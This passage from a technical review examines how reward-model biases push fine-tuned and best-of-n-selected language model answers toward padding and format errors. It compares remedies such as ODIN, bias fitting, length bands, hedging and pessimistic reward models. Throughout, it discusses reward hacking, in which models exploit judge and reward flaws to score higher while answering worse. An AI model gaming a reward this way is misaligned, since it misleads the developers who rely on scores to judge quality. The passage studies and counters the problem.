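The researchers measured redundancy more directly on scientific questions by having a judge check whether each answer contained only useful material and avoided repetition. The share of answers that passed fell by 35 to 36 percentage points after GRPO. When comparing whole answers, the same judge still usually preferred the GRPO model's, while a judge from another company usually preferred the original model's. When a model becomes both more complete and more repetitive, win rates can therefore favor either version, depending on the judge.

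These results don't establish that RFT on a model's own answers produces more concise output than GRPO. Other models wrote the selected answers, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so the fine-tuned model could have learned a better style from those answers. The researchers don't report the fine-tuned model's answer length on medical questions. On writing tasks, its answers were 19% to 55% longer than those of a GRPO model trained with a revised rubric.

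Fine-tuning also did worse than GRPO outside the open-ended tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points, while GRPO raised it by 7. This test is not graded with a rubric. It has only 198 questions, so scores varied considerably between training runs.

The amount of optimization is another likely reason for the difference in medical answers. Choosing the best of six candidates moves the target distribution at most 0.96 nats from the one that produced them. The main GRPO runs had no KL penalty and ran for 300 steps. In repeat runs that the researchers tracked, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end.

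The two projects differ on which method gives better HealthBench scores. Their starting models and training recipes were different, but the choice of judge can also change the size of an improvement considerably. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same GRPO model gained 17.7 points in coverage under a judge from the training judge's family and 5.5 under a judge from another family. A fair comparison therefore needs an evaluation independent of the training reward, since the method that optimizes the reward harder can also gain more from the judge's mistakes.

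Answer length can vary widely within one method, even at similar scores. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 gave answers of 12,300 characters and a HealthBench coverage score of 27.7, while a coefficient of 0.04 gave answers of 4,100 characters and a score of 28.4. Under the idealized formula for equal reward, runs with such similar scores would have similar lengths, though HealthBench coverage is only a stand-in for the training reward. One RFT run and one online DPO run could therefore differ threefold in length because of their settings.

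## Whether a better score or selection rule removes the problem

If a biased reward causes the verbosity, correcting the score alone should bring answers back to about their original length. In one PPO experiment, it nearly did. Correcting the score has improved format much less, however. Researchers appear to have tested only one of the proposed remedies, format filters, directly in RFT. The evidence on the others comes from best-of-n sampling and other training methods.

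### Scoring length and quality separately

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output layers, or heads. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training has three goals:

1. The sum $r_Q + r_L$ should predict human preferences, under the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
2. The length score should rise with length, and the quality score should be unrelated to it. The loss for this goal is $|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers.
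3. The two heads should rely on different features of the text, so another loss pushes their weights towards being orthogonal.

The length head absorbs the preferences that length alone can explain. Developers then discard it and use only $r_Q$.

On held-out conversations, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But that correlation is measured across answers to many prompts, whereas best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. The quality head matched people's preference in 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer and 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so the quality head must have favored the longer answer in about 73%, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. A score can therefore have almost no overall correlation with length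 and still favor longer answers to a given prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested ODIN with PPO and with ReMax, a variant of REINFORCE, but not with best-of-n. They started from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and compared trained models at similar average lengths. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the ODIN models higher than models trained with an ordinary reward, including those with a length penalty. Eight student raters also preferred the ODIN models when comparing models that averaged between 230 and 260 tokens. These comparisons show that ODIN produces better answers at a given length, but not that it restores the original length.

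### Keeping length where the question needs it

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that corrections like ODIN treat all questions alike. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a broad subject may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one. Their reward model keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

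$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

In best-of-n, every candidate for a prompt would have the same $w(x)$, so the weight would set a separate length penalty for each prompt.

Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with PPO on WebGPT questions. The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens. The next table compares their method with ODIN and with the balanced preference data that Singhal and colleagues tried. GPT-4o judged each model against the one trained with the ordinary reward, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

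| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% | 28% |

PPO lengthened answers by 63 tokens with the ordinary reward and by only 8 with ODIN. Since the training method was the same, this is strong evidence that the reward caused most of the growth in length. With balanced data, the correction went too far, and answers became much shorter than before training.

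The win rates suggest that some of those 63 tokens were useful. Bu and colleagues divided the questions into those where length mattered and those where it didn't. ODIN lost to the ordinary reward by 40% to 26% where length mattered and won by 30% to 22% where it didn't. The adaptive model won in both groups, by 40% to 30% and 34% to 26% respectively. Bu and colleagues classified the data by comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, which is only a rough guide to how much detail a question needs. GPT-4o may also be biased toward long answers, but that can't explain why the adaptive model beat a model with longer answers.

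Bu and colleagues did not test best-of-n. In their preliminary experiments, length exploitation did not appear with every model and dataset, so some developers may have no length bias to correct.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

A linear length correction can also fail because the bias may not grow linearly with length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. Subtracting 0.02 points per token removes the bias for answers of up to 100 tokens, but it takes 6 points from a 300-token answer that gained only 2.

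In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) first train an ordinary reward model. They then learn the shape of its length bias by training a small second network to predict its scores from answer length alone. The reward model is trained further on human preferences, with an extra loss that makes its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can track whatever bias remains.

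The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) described the effect on the longest answers as erratic. The flattening fits the earlier caution that the best-of-n length formula overstates growth if the reward levels off.

The researchers tested the corrected reward both for choosing the best of eight answers at inference and for relabeling 8,000 existing preference pairs for offline DPO. Each cell in the next table gives the average length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model.

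| Reward model | Best of 8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best of 8, Gemma2-9B | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 148, 68.3% | 179, 62.9% | 254, 58.6% | 267, 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 144, 69.2% | 158, 62.7% | 227, 57.7% | 250, 57.8% |
| ODIN | 115, 71.4% | 168, 63.5% | 244, 58.9% | 214, 58.0% |
| Bias fitting | 125, 72.6% | 123, 66.7% | 174, 62.2% | 189, 59.5% |

In these experiments, bias fitting shortened answers by 16% to 31% and raised every win rate by 2 to 4 points. The published accuracies imply that the corrected Qwen reward model picked the longer answer in about 58% of pairs, down from 65%. People picked the longer answer in about 59% of pairs, so the correction removed the model's excess preference for length without reversing it.

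The reward doesn't seem to be the only cause of the length. With the corrected reward, the Qwen model trained with DPO still wrote longer answers (174 tokens) than the ones best-of-8 selected with the ordinary reward (148 tokens). The DPO pairs came from an existing dataset, whose style could have affected the model. DPO can also move probability to long answers that nobody scored, as in the experiment by Gui and colleagues.

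The evidence that the reward is to blame is weaker for format. With bias fitting, the Qwen DPO model followed every instruction on 19.0% of IFEval prompts, up from 17.4%, and the Gemma DPO model did so on 19.6%, up from 18.0%. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so each gain is about nine prompts and could easily be chance. Both models still missed at least one instruction on about four prompts in five.

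### Three selection rules on one set of answers

Developers who can't retrain the reward model can change how they select answers. Suppose a prompt asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice and requires the last line to be "Answer: yes" or "Answer: no". The model writes these five answers, shown with scores made up for this example.

| Answer | Content | Tokens | Score | Answer line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
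| Terse | The answer line alone | 10 | 0.9 | Present |
| Complete | Advice on cooling and storing the rice | 60 | 1.6 | Present |
| Unfinished | The same advice | 55 | 1.8 | Missing |
| Padded | The same advice, then serving suggestions | 150 | 2.3 | Present |
| Sprawling | A list of tips on freezing rice, pasta and bread | 240 | 2.6 | Missing |

The complete answer is the one we would want to train on, but the score alone selects the sprawling one.

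A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's score for each token. A comparison within length bands measures how far an answer's score exceeds the typical score for answers of similar length. Suppose developers have found typical scores of 0.8 for answers below 50 tokens, 1.3 for 50 to 99, 2.1 for 100 to 199, and 2.5 for 200 or more. A hard format filter discards every answer without the answer line.

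| Selection rule | Selected answer |
|---|---|
| Score alone | Sprawling |
| Penalty of 0.005 per token | Padded |
| Penalty of 0.01 per token | Unfinished |
| Penalty of 0.03 per token | Terse |
| Length bands | Unfinished |
| Format filter | Padded |
| Format filter and penalty of 0.01 | Complete |
| Format filter and length bands | Complete |

A length penalty alone cannot select the complete answer, because the unfinished answer is shorter and also scores higher. The format filter removes the unfinished answer but not the padded one. Even with the filter, the complete answer is selected only if the penalty is between about 0.008 and 0.014 per token. A smaller penalty selects the padded answer, and a larger one selects the terse answer, which omits the advice on cooling and storage.

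Length bands work like a rough form of bias fitting in which the typical score can vary with length in any way. Each band needs enough scored answers for a reliable average.

Developers can estimate the penalty from their own samples. Subtracting $\alpha L$ from the reward removes its linear relationship with length when

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_L}$$

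In the earlier example, where answers averaged 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80 and $\rho$ was 0.5, this gives a penalty of 0.00625 standard deviations of reward per token. The best of 16 answers would then average 200 tokens instead of 271. Chen and colleagues tuned the penalty by trial and error because, they point out, the covariance keeps changing during reinforcement learning as the model's answers change. In RFT with fixed samples, developers could measure the covariance once per round.

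Developers can't determine from the formula whether they should remove the relationship between score and length. If length has nothing to do with quality, the penalty raises the quality gain from best-of-16 from 1.53 standard deviations to the full 1.77. But if the original score measured quality perfectly and longer answers really were better, the same penalty lowers the gain from 1.77 to 1.53. The scores and lengths are identical in both cases, so developers need other evidence, such as human comparisons of answers with and without the extra material.

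A hard filter creates a different problem by leaving fewer answers to choose from. If a quarter of the answers comply, filtering 16 samples leaves about four, and the best of four scores only about one standard deviation above average. The filter is also most likely to drop the prompts on which the model most needs to learn the format. Suppose the model follows the format 60% of the time on easy prompts and 5% on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Hard prompts then make up only 16% of the filtered training set with four samples per prompt, and 36% with 16.

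### Setting the length of a list on purpose

A selection rule can also lengthen answers deliberately. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews computer code. Its critiques are lists in which each item quotes a piece of code and explains what is wrong with it. After training the model with PPO, the researchers used a search procedure to choose each critique:

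1. The procedure forces the model to begin a new quotation and samples four ways of continuing.
2. It keeps the two critiques that the reward model scores highest.
3. It forces another quotation onto each of these, samples again, and repeats for four rounds in total, which produces 28 critiques.
4. It returns the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{score} + w \times \text{number of quoted problems}$$

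Suppose three critiques list two, four and six problems and have scores of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4. The selection rule adds $w$ times the number of problems to each score and picks the critique with the highest total. When $w$ is 0, it picks the list of two. When $w$ is 0.2, the totals are 1.9, 2.0 and 1.6, so it picks the list of four, and when $w$ is 0.5, it picks the list of six. McAleese and colleagues chose four weights that produced lists averaging two, three, four and five problems.

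Longer lists were more likely to include a given bug but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. This is the same trade-off between recall and precision as in the Security Council example. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for the people using the critiques, so they left the weight as a setting.

The researchers used this rule only at inference. If developers trained a model on the selected critiques, $w$ would also affect how many items the model learned to list. A negative weight would favor shorter lists, if the model sometimes wrote them. The rule makes the preference for list length explicit, whereas an ordinary reward model may contain a similar preference that nobody chose.

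### Selecting less aggressively

Developers can also keep the faulty score and rely on it less. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. The simplest way to hedge is to draw fewer samples. Another is soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ answers and picks answer $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

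At $\lambda = 0$ this is a random choice, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The researchers also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random and comes very close to the ideal KL-penalized policy.

The HedgeTune algorithm finds the setting at which true quality peaks. For soft best-of-n, this is the value of $\lambda$ at which the score and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected answers, so stronger selection would bring no further gain.

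In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true reward. They altered some of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In runs where ordinary best-of-n eventually made answers worse, hedging avoided the decline. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it.

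HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of answers. To use it against verbosity, developers would need a judge that penalizes padding, because scores that reward padding would lead HedgeTune to select more strongly.

Hedging works better against rare answers with badly inflated scores than against a steady preference for length. In the example with 200-token answers, reducing $n$ from 16 to 4 lowers the winners' average length from 271 tokens to 241, but it also lowers their average reward from 1.77 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of reward still adds 40 tokens. Soft selection has the same limitation. With $\lambda$ at 1, it would choose the sprawling answer about rice 36% of the time and the complete one 13% of the time, less often than a random choice would.

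### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A more targeted approach is to lower the scores of unusual answers, on which a reward model is most likely to be wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it has seen. Their method subtracts this error from the score, so an unusual answer needs a higher reward to be selected.

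They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. Each cell in the next table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
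| Reward and familiarity | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Combining the two worked best on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, leaving out the reward worked better, which suggests that the reward model was unreliable there. Making the small network larger helped it reproduce the representations more accurately but made selection less accurate, because it could then reproduce those of unusual answers too.

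In one of their examples, a problem about laundry required the result on a marked final line. The reward model ranked a long answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, although its result was wrong and it left out the required line. Subtracting the penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different problem, subtracting the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

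The penalty could improve format here because most of the answers used to train the small network probably followed the required format. If a model usually padded its answers or left out the required line, those faults would be typical of the training answers, and the penalty would favor them. The method therefore seems better suited to preserving good length and format than to correcting faults in them. Also, the main results measure accuracy, so the examples are only indirect evidence about length and format.

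Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead build the caution into the reward model. They take a trained reward model and repeatedly let it choose the best of $n$ answers. Each update lowers the chosen answer's score relative to a reference answer, while a second term keeps the model accurate on human preferences:

$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{\text{best}})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\right] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

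An answer can then keep a high score only if the preference data support it. In summarizing online posts, best-of-n selection beat human-written summaries in 39.2% of comparisons with the revised reward model and 32.0% with the original. Xu and colleagues call this rejection sampling, but it happens at inference. They also trained a model with PPO using the revised reward and no KL penalty. It moved far from its starting point but still performed about as well as or better than models trained with DPO and related methods.

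This approach should lower the scores of padded answers that win because of a gap in the preference data. If the people who provided the data preferred padding, the second term would preserve that preference. The win rates don't show which of these happened, or whether the summaries became shorter.

### From selected answers to a fine-tuned model

Researchers have tested most of these remedies either at inference or with a training method other than RFT.

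| Remedy | Best-of-n or search at inference | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes | PPO, ReMax, offline DPO |
| Adaptive length correction | No | PPO |
| Bias fitting | Yes | Offline DPO |
| Length penalty | Yes | PPO, ReMax, offline DPO, GRPO |
| Format filter | No | RFT |
| CriticGPT's search rule | Yes | No |
| Hedging | Yes | No |
| Pessimistic selection | Yes | No |
| Pessimistic reward model | Yes | PPO |

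The RFT test of a format filter, by Tang and colleagues, used models that had almost no format errors left to repair. ODIN, bias fitting and length penalties are the most promising methods for controlling length, because they shortened answers both at inference and after training. An RFT model that copied the selected answers well should show at least part of the improvement.

A small remaining bias might be tolerable in a single round. If a correction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.5 to 0.1, best-of-16 would add 14 tokens to the 200-token answers instead of 71. The additions could accumulate over several rounds, so developers would have to measure the correlation again in each round.

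Correcting a score for length can also give other biases more influence. In the earlier example, lists raised an answer's score by half a standard deviation, and best-of-16 increased the share of answers with lists from 40% to 62%. Suppose length accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and was unrelated to lists. Removing its effect would reduce the spread of the scores but leave the bonus for lists unchanged, so the bonus would decide more comparisons and the share would rise to about 65%. Two earlier results fit this pattern. OffsetBias favored lists more often than the model it was built from, and Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made their model overconfident.

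Pessimistic selection would also be harder in repeated RFT, because each round changes which answers are typical. If developers kept the original small network, it could penalize improvements as unfamiliar. If they retrained it on the latest model's answers, any padding the model had already learned would count as normal.
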